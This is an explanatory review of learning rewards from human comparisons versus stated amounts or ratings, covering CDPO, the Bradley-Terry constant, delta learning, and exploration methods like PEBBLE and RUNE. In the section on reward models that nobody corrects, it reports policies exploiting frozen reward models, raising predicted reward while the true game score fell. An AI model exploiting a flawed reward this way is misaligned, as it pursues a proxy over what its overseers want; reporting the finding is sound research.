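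With enough data to cover every prompt and answer, this approach provably always selects the preferred model. The proof assumes that the amount by which people say they prefer an answer equals the true difference in reward, so it can't show that the amounts they state are accurate. Choosing a model requires knowing how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but not the absolute quality of either, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which model is best.

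The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an older Anthropic dataset, with amounts stated by five labellers. The labellers reported that stating an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures 6.34 higher than a reply that was only a spreadsheet error message. In another pair, the difference in value between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13.

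The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly, but people in that research were valuing things they could buy. Some labellers also used a different scale, on which a reference improvement was worth 1, and the dataset includes both scales. To make labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this removes any real difference in how much labellers care overall. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, and agreement in a separate check was about 67%.

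Whitfill and Slocum give two pieces of evidence that the amounts contain information that Bradley-Terry misses. The more convincing is that a model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The first model was bound to have some advantage, since only it was trained to predict amounts, but it would have had none if the amounts were pure noise.

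The other evidence is that the amounts have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because the logistic curve in that model describes how answers vary for a single pair. The model allows any spread of true differences across the 25,000 pairs.

### Do the amounts produce better models?

Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO and CDPO in three experiments. In the first, they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Each method used the labellers' judgements of individual answers to choose a mixture of the two models. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and DPO did so 83.3% of the time. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. Some cases counted as right for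 both because the labeller liked the two models equally.

This is the best evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs, since people judged the overall result directly. It also suggests that the order of preference is often enough, because DPO got five of six cases right without amounts. Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of this experiment in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which could have exaggerated the difference. An experiment with three prompts also can't show how large the advantage would be for a chatbot that answers millions.

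In the second experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, separately with CDPO and DPO, using simulated labels. A reward model scored pairs of answers. CDPO used the exact difference in score, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. CDPO raised the average reward above the starting model's by 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data, although those figures only support about a seventh.

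The simulation also favoured CDPO much more than real labelling would. CDPO's amounts had no errors, and the same reward model that supplied them also graded the results. DPO's simulated labeller never made a mistake, even when the two options were nearly equal. Those mistakes are the only information about preference strength that Bradley-Terry could have used. The experiment therefore shows what exact amounts add to error-free comparisons, but not what they would add to ordinary human choices.

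The third experiment used the real labels in CardinalPrefs and the same training procedure. The first five rows of the table show how often each model gave a higher score to the answer people preferred, on pairs it hadn't trained on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
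| Pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, CDPO didn't get many more pairs right, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. However, the scores are poor, and several are below the 50% that random guessing would get. They also depend heavily on the size of the penalty for drift. When all pairs counted equally, CDPO scored 65% and DPO 50% with a weaker penalty, but both scored 34% with a stronger one.

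Arena-Hard is a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. The model trained with CDPO won about 55% more often than the one trained with DPO, but both lost more than nine times out of ten. On three tests with objectively correct answers (TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval), the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other. Whitfill and Slocum report statistical significance only for the first experiment, and their paper is a preprint. The advantage in real training therefore still needs independent confirmation with stronger models and several labellers per pair.

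## What is lost when every option is poor

The Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences using only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one reward model scores a chatbot's two answers to a medical question 2 and 1, and another scores them −9 and −10. Both predict a 73% preference for the better answer, so no number of comparisons can show which reward model is right. If zero marks the line between a helpful answer and a harmful one, both answers are safe to send under the first reward model, and neither is safe under the second.

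In a language model, the constant can differ for each prompt, because people compare answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 100 to the reward of every answer about eggs and subtract 7 from every answer about tax without changing any predicted choice. A reward of 3 for an answer about eggs and 1 for an answer about tax therefore doesn't show that the answer about eggs is better. Training produces some constant for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine its value.

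### Choosing among answers

A chatbot that has to answer every prompt doesn't need to know the constant. Whitfill and Slocum prove this in their Theorem A.2. They give each model $\pi$ a total value, which adds up the rewards of its answers, weighted by how likely it is to give them:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

The theorem holds that two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, rank all possible models in the same order if and only if there is a positive number $a$ and a constant $b(x)$ for each prompt such that

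$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x)$$

Such a change does not affect the ranking because the probabilities of a model's answers to one prompt add up to 1, so the change adds exactly $b(x)$ to every model's total for each prompt. With one prompt about eggs and one about tax, the constants above raise every model's total by 93.

The proof in the other direction uses random mixtures of models. If two reward functions rank all models and mixtures the same way, the total under one must be a straight-line function of the total under the other. Whitfill and Slocum then hold all but one prompt fixed and show that the remainder after scaling can't depend on the answer. The scale $a$ has to be the same for every prompt because it governs the trade-offs between, for example, medical answers and poems. But no number of comparisons between whole models would give any information about $b(x)$.

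Asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another doesn't recover the constant either, since $b(x)$ cancels there too.

White and colleagues are therefore right that a learner with only plain comparisons can't determine how close it has come to what the user wants. But it can still keep improving. The constant matters only when a decision changes how many times the learner receives it.

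### Deciding whether to answer at all

Suppose the chatbot can also hand the medical question to a doctor. Sending its best answer might be sensible if that answer is worth 2 and reckless if it is worth −9. Picking the best of 64 answers doesn't solve the problem, because even that answer could be dangerous.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has the same difficulty. Suppose each of five new versions beats the one before it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last version's reward is 5 higher than the original's, so it should beat the original 99% of the time. That is real progress, but the rewards might have risen from −10 to −5, and every version might still be unfit for use.

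### Tasks that can end early

Many tasks end when the learner succeeds or fails, so its behaviour determines how many rewards it collects. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that adding a constant to every reward can then reverse the learner's goal.

Suppose a robot waiter has to carry a plate to a customer and gets a reward of −1 for each step. The table shows what happens if the reward model adds 2 to the reward for every step.

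| Reward per step | Direct route, 4 steps | Detour, 10 steps | Never arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −10 | falls without limit |
| +1 | 4 | 10 | rises without limit |

The robot takes the direct route with the original reward, but with the shifted one it does best by never reaching the table. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two rewards. If each clip lasts three steps, the shift adds 6 to both totals, so the difference between them stays the same.

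As a partial repair, Knox and colleagues suggest including clips in which the task ends early and filling the remaining time with steps worth zero. With −1 per step, a three-step clip in which the robot arrives after one step is worth −1 + 0 + 0 = −1, while three steps along the corridor are worth −3. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the arrival 88% of the time. With +1 per step, the totals are 1 and 3 and the prediction falls to 12%, so people's choices can now show which reward is wrong.

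The effect was large in an experiment where people recruited on Mechanical Turk compared clips from a delivery game. In the game, a vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Knox and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best possible policy scored 1. Without the clips that ended early, the standard method scored −12.7. With those clips included, it reached near-optimal performance every time, even when the researchers divided the comparisons into five or ten parts and trained on each separately.

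The repair assumes that time after the end of a task is worth nothing, which people's choices don't show. The assumption would be wrong if finishing freed the robot to do something else useful. Other researchers have set the constant differently, such as with the zero average that Christiano and colleagues use, or have made every episode equally long. Knox and colleagues object that papers rarely explain what these methods assume about the person's goals.

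They also question whether people judge clips by adding up rewards. Their alternative, the regret model, assumes that people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the table, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of -2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the steps towards the table have a regret of 0, and the steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. A person will prefer the first clip if they want the plate delivered, but not if they want the robot to keep walking.

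If people choose this way, their comparisons do reveal the constant. In the delivery experiment, the regret model scored 0.999 even without the clips that ended early. The constant is therefore lost partly because of the formula researchers use to interpret the choices. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in a task they don't know well.

The follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) predicts the effect of a wrong constant from the total reward of loops, which are paths that return the learner to where it started. If the best loop has a positive total, the learner can repeat it forever and will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will end the task even when it should continue.

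They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people who chose according to the regret model. One learner treated the fitted numbers as rewards and added them up over time. The other took the action with the highest number at each step, a choice that adding a constant can't affect. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73. In the other two runs, both learners were close to optimal. The researchers warn that a bias towards finishing or continuing often remains even after they add clips that end early.

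Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots as if each reply were a complete task, even within a long conversation. The constant is then harmless because developers don't add up rewards across replies. If they did, a positive constant would favour prolonging the conversation, and a negative one would favour ending it early.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

A learner can improve without knowing whether either of two answers is good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write something better than either.

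They first tested this by counting bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, normally used an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while using DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1. Training with the reverse preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

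In this experiment, the model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but the pairs gave no indication of how many were enough. The model went far beyond any example it had seen and ended up making nearly every word a heading.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained only by imitation. In the standard next stage of training, large models write answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models in the same family and always labelled the larger one's answer as better. The table gives average scores on 11 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

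| Pairs used for training | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score of Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | several large models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the expensive data, and even answers from a model that scored 11 points below Tülu helped. In a similar test, OLMo-2-7B scored 55.0 with weak pairs and 54.8 with its standard data. The labels weren't perfect, since about a fifth of them differed from GPT-4o's.

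"Weak" here means no better than the model in training, not necessarily bad. GPT-4o gave the preferred answers from Qwen 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the standard data. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about pairs a person would call "both bad".

Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, Tülu's gains grew with the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points out of 5, then levelled off. In some cases the quality of the answers themselves also mattered. Preferred answers from Qwen 1.5B helped less than their gap predicted, and it was the only source of preferred answers much weaker than Tülu. Pairing answers from the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, with answers from the 32 or 14 billion parameter model made Tülu worse. In those runs DPO made both answers less likely, and the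 researchers suspect that this taught Tülu to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner, which sorts points into two classes with a straight boundary. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. Call this cosine $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. It can help if

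$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes.

Suppose the cosines are 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student. The teachers are then right 60% and 53% of the time, and the student 80%. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the teachers can still improve the student if $s$ is below 0.09. The teachers' mistakes largely cancel or point in unrelated directions, while the difference between the teachers points partly towards the truth.

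In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so $s$ is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs of teachers then meet the condition, but training has to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors. The condition could be harder to meet for language models. If the student and teachers learned from much the same text, the better teacher may share the student's mistakes, and training the student to prefer that teacher's answers would reinforce those mistakes.

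### Attempts to repeat the result

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the test to mathematical reasoning, where an answer has to stay consistent over many steps. Training a model to imitate a weaker model's solutions made it worse, but training it with DPO on pairs of those solutions improved it about as much as using pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares several models trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with models trained on an existing dataset of answers from many sources. The existing dataset improved every model on average. With the Qwen pairs, half of the models got worse, and the rest either stayed the same or improved much less than with the existing dataset.

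Data from other pairs of generators did slightly better but fell far short of the existing data. Some of these pairs included models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, so poor answers can't fully explain the gap. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the learner may pick up differences in style unrelated to quality. These results weaken the claim that any two models of different sizes are enough, but leave open whether varied pairs of weak answers would work.

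### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) come closer to the case where every option is poor, because they removed all the correct answers. Their four tasks were finding shortest paths, filling gaps in a knowledge puzzle, writing biographies and answering commonsense questions. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

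Three language models wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers discarded the correct ones. A language model then judged which of two wrong answers was less wrong. The researchers used DPO to train Llama3-8B several times, each time on 4,000 pairs chosen in a different way.

Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, although this training included no correct answers. The remaining wrong answers also became less wrong. The largest gain was on shortest paths, where accuracy rose from 14% to 30%. On two related tasks outside the training data, wrong answers became less wrong, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average.

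Pairs of a right and a wrong answer generally improved accuracy more than pairs of two wrong answers. On the three tasks where the researchers tested both, right-wrong pairs raised accuracy by up to 13 points on average, while the best set of wrong-only pairs raised it by about 6. The exception was the shortest-path task, where accuracy was 30% with the best wrong-only pairs and 27% with right-wrong pairs.

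It is less clear that the model learned from how the answers were ranked. Yao and colleagues found no significant link between label accuracy and the rise in the proportion of correct answers, and labels based on the true solutions did no better than GPT-4o's. Training with the pairs reversed, as Geng and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the less wrong answer.

### When every rating is "bad"

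When a person rates every clip "bad", the ratings show that all the clips are poor but not which are worse. Comparisons can still put the clips in order, as long as the person can tell which of two is worse. A finer rating scale would help only if the person used its lower end to distinguish "bad" from "very bad".

Yao and colleagues observed something similar with AI judges. When language models scored wrong answers from 0 to 5, they often gave the same score to answers that were wrong to different degrees. When GPT-4o compared each pair in both orders and the researchers dropped inconsistent verdicts, it identified the less wrong answer 62% of the time. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in score, the answer with the higher score was the less wrong one 71% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out most of the pairs that were close.

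Ratings do not automatically give the learned reward a fixed zero either. The words "bad" and "good" refer to absolute quality, but the rescaling in White and colleagues' method leaves the reward without one.

### Putting the zero back

One remedy is to add a "both are bad" button. Chatbot Arena has one, and the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could reject both answers as invalid. The button helps the reward model only if the developer treats it differently from an ordinary tie, because training on a tie only pushes the two rewards closer together.

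Suppose people find an answer acceptable with probability $\sigma(r)$, and judge each answer independently. If the rewards are 2 and 1, they should reject both answers about 3% of the time. If the rewards are −9 and −10, they should reject both more than 99.9% of the time. A few queries with the button would therefore distinguish the two reward models from the start of this section, which no number of plain comparisons could do.

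A developer can also include a reference answer of known quality and set its reward to zero. If 27% of people prefer a new answer to the reference, the new answer's reward is about −1. For the medical question, the reference could be a reply that tells the user to see a doctor. A negative reward would then mean that the chatbot should give that reply instead of answering the question.

Because the constant can differ for each prompt, each prompt needs its own reference, or the developer has to assume that references are equally good across prompts. People need to compare the reference with only one answer per prompt, as long as other comparisons link that answer to the rest. The reference should also be fairly close in quality to the answers, because if people always prefer it, the comparisons show only that the answers are well below it. The zero-reward steps that Knox and colleagues add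 after a task ends work the same way, with "finished" as the reference, and their delivery experiment shows how much a fixed reference can matter.

Another option is to ask whether each answer is good or bad, without pairing it with another, and train on those labels directly. KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes answers labelled good more likely than they were under the starting model and answers labelled bad less likely. If every answer is bad, KTO can still move the model away from them all, but the labels don't show which is the least bad or what to try instead. A reward model fitted to the same labels could have a fixed zero, at the point where people are equally likely to call an answer good or bad.

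Region of Interest Active Learning (ROIAL) was developed for exoskeletons, motorised frames that move a person's legs, where an unsuitable gait can be uncomfortable or unsafe. The user compares gaits and also gives individual gaits an ordinal label. Comparisons alone could show that one gait is better than another, but not that both should be avoided. The program therefore uses the labels to estimate which settings to avoid, and concentrates its questions on the rest.

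## Whether comparisons trap a learner in a local optimum

A learner that can't tell whether its best option is any good might settle for it too early. For this reason, White and colleagues suggest that comparisons may trap a learner in a local optimum, though their experiments did not measure this. Whether a learner settles also depends on what it tries next.

### Two peaks

Suppose the robot cook can set its stove anywhere from 0 to 10, and the eggs have these rewards:

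| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The robot starts at setting 1 and tries only the settings next to its current one. People prefer the eggs from setting 2 to those from setting 1, so it moves to 2. They then prefer 2 to both 1 and 3, so it stays there with a reward of 3, although another setting would give it 10.

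Exact scores would leave the robot in the same place, because its current setting would score 3 and the settings on either side would score 2.

Suppose people call eggs "good" if the reward is at least 7 and "bad" otherwise. A "bad" rating at 2 gives the robot a reason to keep searching but doesn't show where. These ratings also wouldn't have led it from 1 to 2, since both settings would be rated "bad". A single comparison between 2 and 8 would get the robot out of the local optimum. So would a comparison between 2 and any other setting from 6 upwards, because the robot could then climb to 8 through neighbouring settings.

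The robot is stuck because of which settings it tries. If it also tried one of the other ten settings at random each round, half of them would beat 2, and it would have a 97% chance of escaping within five rounds. People's mistakes could also free it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse of two options 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. Three mistakes in a row, which have about a 2% chance of happening, could move the robot from 2 to 5, and people would then very likely choose 6. A robot that follows exact scores would never leave 2.

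Random jumps become less useful as the problem grows. If the stove had ten dials and the eggs improved only when all ten were in the upper half, a random jump would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. Ratings wouldn't improve those odds, but they would help the robot decide whether to keep trying. After 500 failed jumps, a robot that has only comparisons can't tell whether it has already found the best setting. With ratings, it can keep searching while people call its eggs bad and stop once they call them good. But if no setting gives a reward above 3, the ratings will keep it searching for better eggs than any setting can produce.

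White and colleagues' method has no rule for escaping a local optimum, so a developer would have to add one, such as exploring more while most labels are "bad". The same rule would work with comparisons if people sometimes compared the robot's eggs with a reference plate of known quality.

### Keeping the winner of each pair

The robot in the example uses a simple form of direct search, a family of methods that try new points and keep the best one so far. Scheinberg and Xiong point out that any method based only on comparisons will follow the same path for two reward functions that rank the options identically. Raising the reward at 8 from 10 to 1,000 would therefore not change the robot's path. A robot with exact scores would also be unaffected by the change if it never tried anything near 8.

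Numerical values do help direct-search methods in another way. According to Scheinberg and Xiong, the versions with reasonable guarantees on speed accept a new point only if it improves the objective by a large enough amount, which they can't check from comparisons. Versions that use only comparisons have much weaker guarantees, and their worst-case times grow exponentially. Requiring a minimum improvement makes progress more reliable, but it doesn't reveal where a higher peak is.

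A search can use comparisons without being confined to its neighbours. Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, adapted an established method called CMA-ES, which works in four steps:

1. It draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess.
2. It sorts the batch from best to worst.
3. It moves the centre of the cloud towards the better settings.
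4. It adjusts the size and shape of the cloud, then draws again.

CMA-ES normally receives a score for each setting but uses the scores only to sort the settings. Keselman and colleagues had people do the sorting through pairwise comparisons instead and called the result SortCMA. If people make no mistakes, both versions will try the same settings given the same random draws. So replacing exact scores with correct comparisons can't make this algorithm more likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

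How far the learner explores depends on the width of the distribution it samples from. If the robot cook samples settings from a normal distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will almost never try a setting of 6 or more. With a standard deviation of 3, about 9% of its samples will be 6 or more.

In simulations on four standard test functions, SortCMA converged even when some of the answers were wrong. One of the functions, Ackley's function, has many small local optima, but it is easier to search than the two-peak example because those optima lie on a slope that leads towards the best point overall. Two of the other functions have only one optimum, so they don't test whether a search can escape a local optimum.

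Keselman and colleagues also used SortCMA to tune how a simulated robot walks through crowds. They compared it with a method that uses people's comparisons to fit a reward based on a fixed list of measurements, such as path length. Both methods sampled 165 paths for each of four maps. The 113 people who then ranked the results preferred SortCMA's robot to the other method's 87%, 91%, 55% and 64% of the time on the four maps. Both methods learned from comparisons, so the query format can't explain the difference. On two of the maps, however, people usually preferred the robot with its default settings to the one tuned by SortCMA.

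### A reward model that nobody corrects

A reward model also predicts rewards for behaviour that nobody has judged. If all the comparisons cover settings from 0 to 3, its prediction for 8 is a guess. If the model overrates setting 5, the policy will try it, people will see the eggs, and their answers will lower the prediction. If it underrates setting 8, the policy will avoid it, so nobody will see those eggs and the mistake will remain. Overestimates will also remain if people stop answering.

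Christiano and colleagues compared a learner that received all its comparisons at the beginning, when the policy still acted at random, with one that received them throughout training. A simulated teacher gave 700 answers for each robot task, with five runs, and about 5,500 for each Atari game, with three runs. The learner with only early comparisons did poorly and played the endless volleys in Pong. As its policy improved, it reached situations that were rare in the early clips. Both learners used the same query format, so the difference came from when the teacher answered and which clips it saw.

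In the Atari experiments, the researchers trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly pick up bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found another way for a policy to get stuck. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new policies from scratch. Performance did not significantly improve in any of the games, although a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse. They learned behaviour that the reward model overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell.

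Those policies reached peaks that existed only in the reward model. When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no cases where it persisted. A reward model fitted to ratings and then frozen could have the same false peaks, because no rating would cover the new behaviour either.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a reward model was more likely to learn the wrong goal when the data contained irrelevant features, when people made mistakes in their answers, and when the learner could see only part of the situation. Training a policy on the faulty reward generally led it to behaviour that was unlike anything in the comparisons and had high predicted reward but low true reward.

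A follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), uses the video game CoinRun to illustrate a related problem. The coin is always on the right, so a learner can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. That example comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the game supplies the reward, so the confusion can arise without comparisons. A comparison between a clip in which the player reaches a coin on the left and one in which it runs past the coin to the right could separate the two goals. Ratings of the two clips would also work. If every clip has the coin on the right, neither comparisons nor ratings can reveal the mistake.

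### Pairs that are nearly the same

As a search closes in on a peak, its attempts become more alike. Suppose eggs cooked at a setting of 2 have a reward of 3, and eggs cooked at 2.1 have a reward of 2.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people will choose the better eggs only 52% of the time, whereas they would choose eggs cooked at 8 over eggs cooked at 2 in 99.9% of comparisons. A learner that keeps asking about its latest attempts therefore gets unreliable answers, and even correct answers wouldn't lead it away from a local optimum.

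Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, had to avoid this problem in a robot that plans using a learned model of how its surroundings respond. The robot simulates many sequences of actions and refines the most promising ones over several rounds. By the last round, the sequences can be too similar for people to compare reliably. The researchers therefore save some sequences from every round, including weaker early ones, and show people the pairs that should be most informative. The robot has already simulated these sequences, so the variety requires no extra practice.

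People who used SortCMA could leave a choice to a simple automatic rule when two results looked alike. In later rounds they did so nearly half the time. Rating each result separately avoids these choices, but two nearly identical results will usually get the same rating.

Some methods for choosing questions could make the problem worse. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tested choosing pairs for which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50-50. Two copies of the same clip would get the top score by that measure. Both this method and choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed beat random selection on Quadruped, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. The teacher was a program that could detect the smallest difference in reward, so the experiment didn't show how people would judge very similar clips.

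### When the learner never finds anything good

White and colleagues concede that both ratings and comparisons work less well if the learner never produces good behaviour. The main experiment by Ibarz and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. They gave learners about 1,100 to 6,800 simulated comparisons per game, with or without recordings of an expert player, and ran each version three times.

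Without recorded games, the learners made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help unless the learner also had recordings. In Q\*bert, learners with recordings and the fewest comparisons did better than learners with six times as many comparisons and no recordings. One recorded game was often enough for a significant improvement.

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip earned any and the teacher called them equal. Exact scores would have been no more useful, since both would have been zero. Ibarz and colleagues chose these two games and Hero because earlier research using the games' true scores had found them very hard to play well without demonstrations.

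The recordings also provided better comparisons. In some runs, the program paired each of the learner's early clips with a random clip from the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. This gives the learner something like the comparison between settings 2 and 8. The automatic comparisons used the same query format with different clips, and they improved results in all three hard games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons of the learner's own attempts made it much worse than imitating the expert alone, unless it also had the automatic comparisons.

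Learners given recordings and automatic comparisons scored about 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, while learners given recordings and the true score reached 4,640 and 42,500. The true score gave better results in seven of the nine games, with a larger advantage in Hero (106,000 against 35,000). However, learners with the true score received a reward at every step, while the others had feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

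Annotators sometimes trapped the policy while trying to keep it from getting stuck. Ibarz and colleagues' annotator preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which produced "reward pits" where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also marked down clips in which the player died, which made the policy passive. White and colleagues suggest that people could rate rare states highly, but this might have similar results, because a policy can collect the reward for reaching an unusual place without going further.

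### Exploring before and during the comparisons

Lee and colleagues' method, PEBBLE, has the policy explore before people compare any clips. For 10,000 steps, it rewards the policy for reaching states unlike those already seen, as measured by each new state's distance to one of its nearest neighbours among earlier states. People then compare clips from this more varied behaviour.

PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher to match a policy trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, with ten runs per task. A modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method didn't match its own equivalent trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. Adding PEBBLE's early exploration to that method improved its results on Walker and Quadruped. In a separate test on Quadruped, early exploration helped PEBBLE learn faster and reach a higher final score. *Reward Learning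 through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports far weaker results for PEBBLE on Quadruped, so the size of the benefit may depend on the set-up.

The researchers also taught Hopper to backflip using 50 of their own comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. PEBBLE also reuses past experience more efficiently, so early exploration probably explains only part of the reduction.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy exploring during training. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the policy the total

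$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar r + \beta_t\, s$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the three predictions and $s$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks as training goes on.

Suppose all three models predict a reward of 3 for the robot cook's current setting, and 0, 2 and 4 for setting 8. The average for setting 8 is 2, so a robot that follows the average will stay at its current setting. The standard deviation is about 1.6, and adding it as a bonus with a weight of 1 raises the total for setting 8 to 3.6, which gives the robot a reason to try it. Once people have compared the eggs, the models should agree more closely and the bonus will shrink. But if all three models had predicted 0 for setting 8, there would be no bonus because the models would already agree.

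Liang and colleagues added this bonus to PEBBLE and tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, the table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over five runs with the smaller number of comparisons they tried.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
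| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The bonus improved the average on every task. The large standard deviations suggest that a few runs failed badly while the rest succeeded. For example, four perfect runs and one complete failure would give 0.80 ± 0.40. A trap might produce this pattern, but on Door Close the whole difference could come from one run, which could easily be luck. Other exploration bonuses, which rewarded the policy for reaching new or unpredictable situations, also made PEBBLE learn faster, though less than RUNE did.

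A newer method, *UBP2* (2026), combines this idea with planning. It scores each plan by adding the predicted reward to the uncertainty about that reward, how the environment will respond and what the plan will lead to later. It also selects clips that look promising but uncertain for people to judge. On most tasks it succeeded earlier than methods that planned without favouring uncertainty or did not plan at all.

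All these methods use ordinary comparisons, and their improvements come from changing what the learner tries. White and colleagues note that PEBBLE's improvements could be added to their ratings method.

### Changing only the question

To find out whether comparisons themselves cause traps, researchers would have to keep exploration the same, change only the query format and count how many learners got stuck. None of these studies did this.

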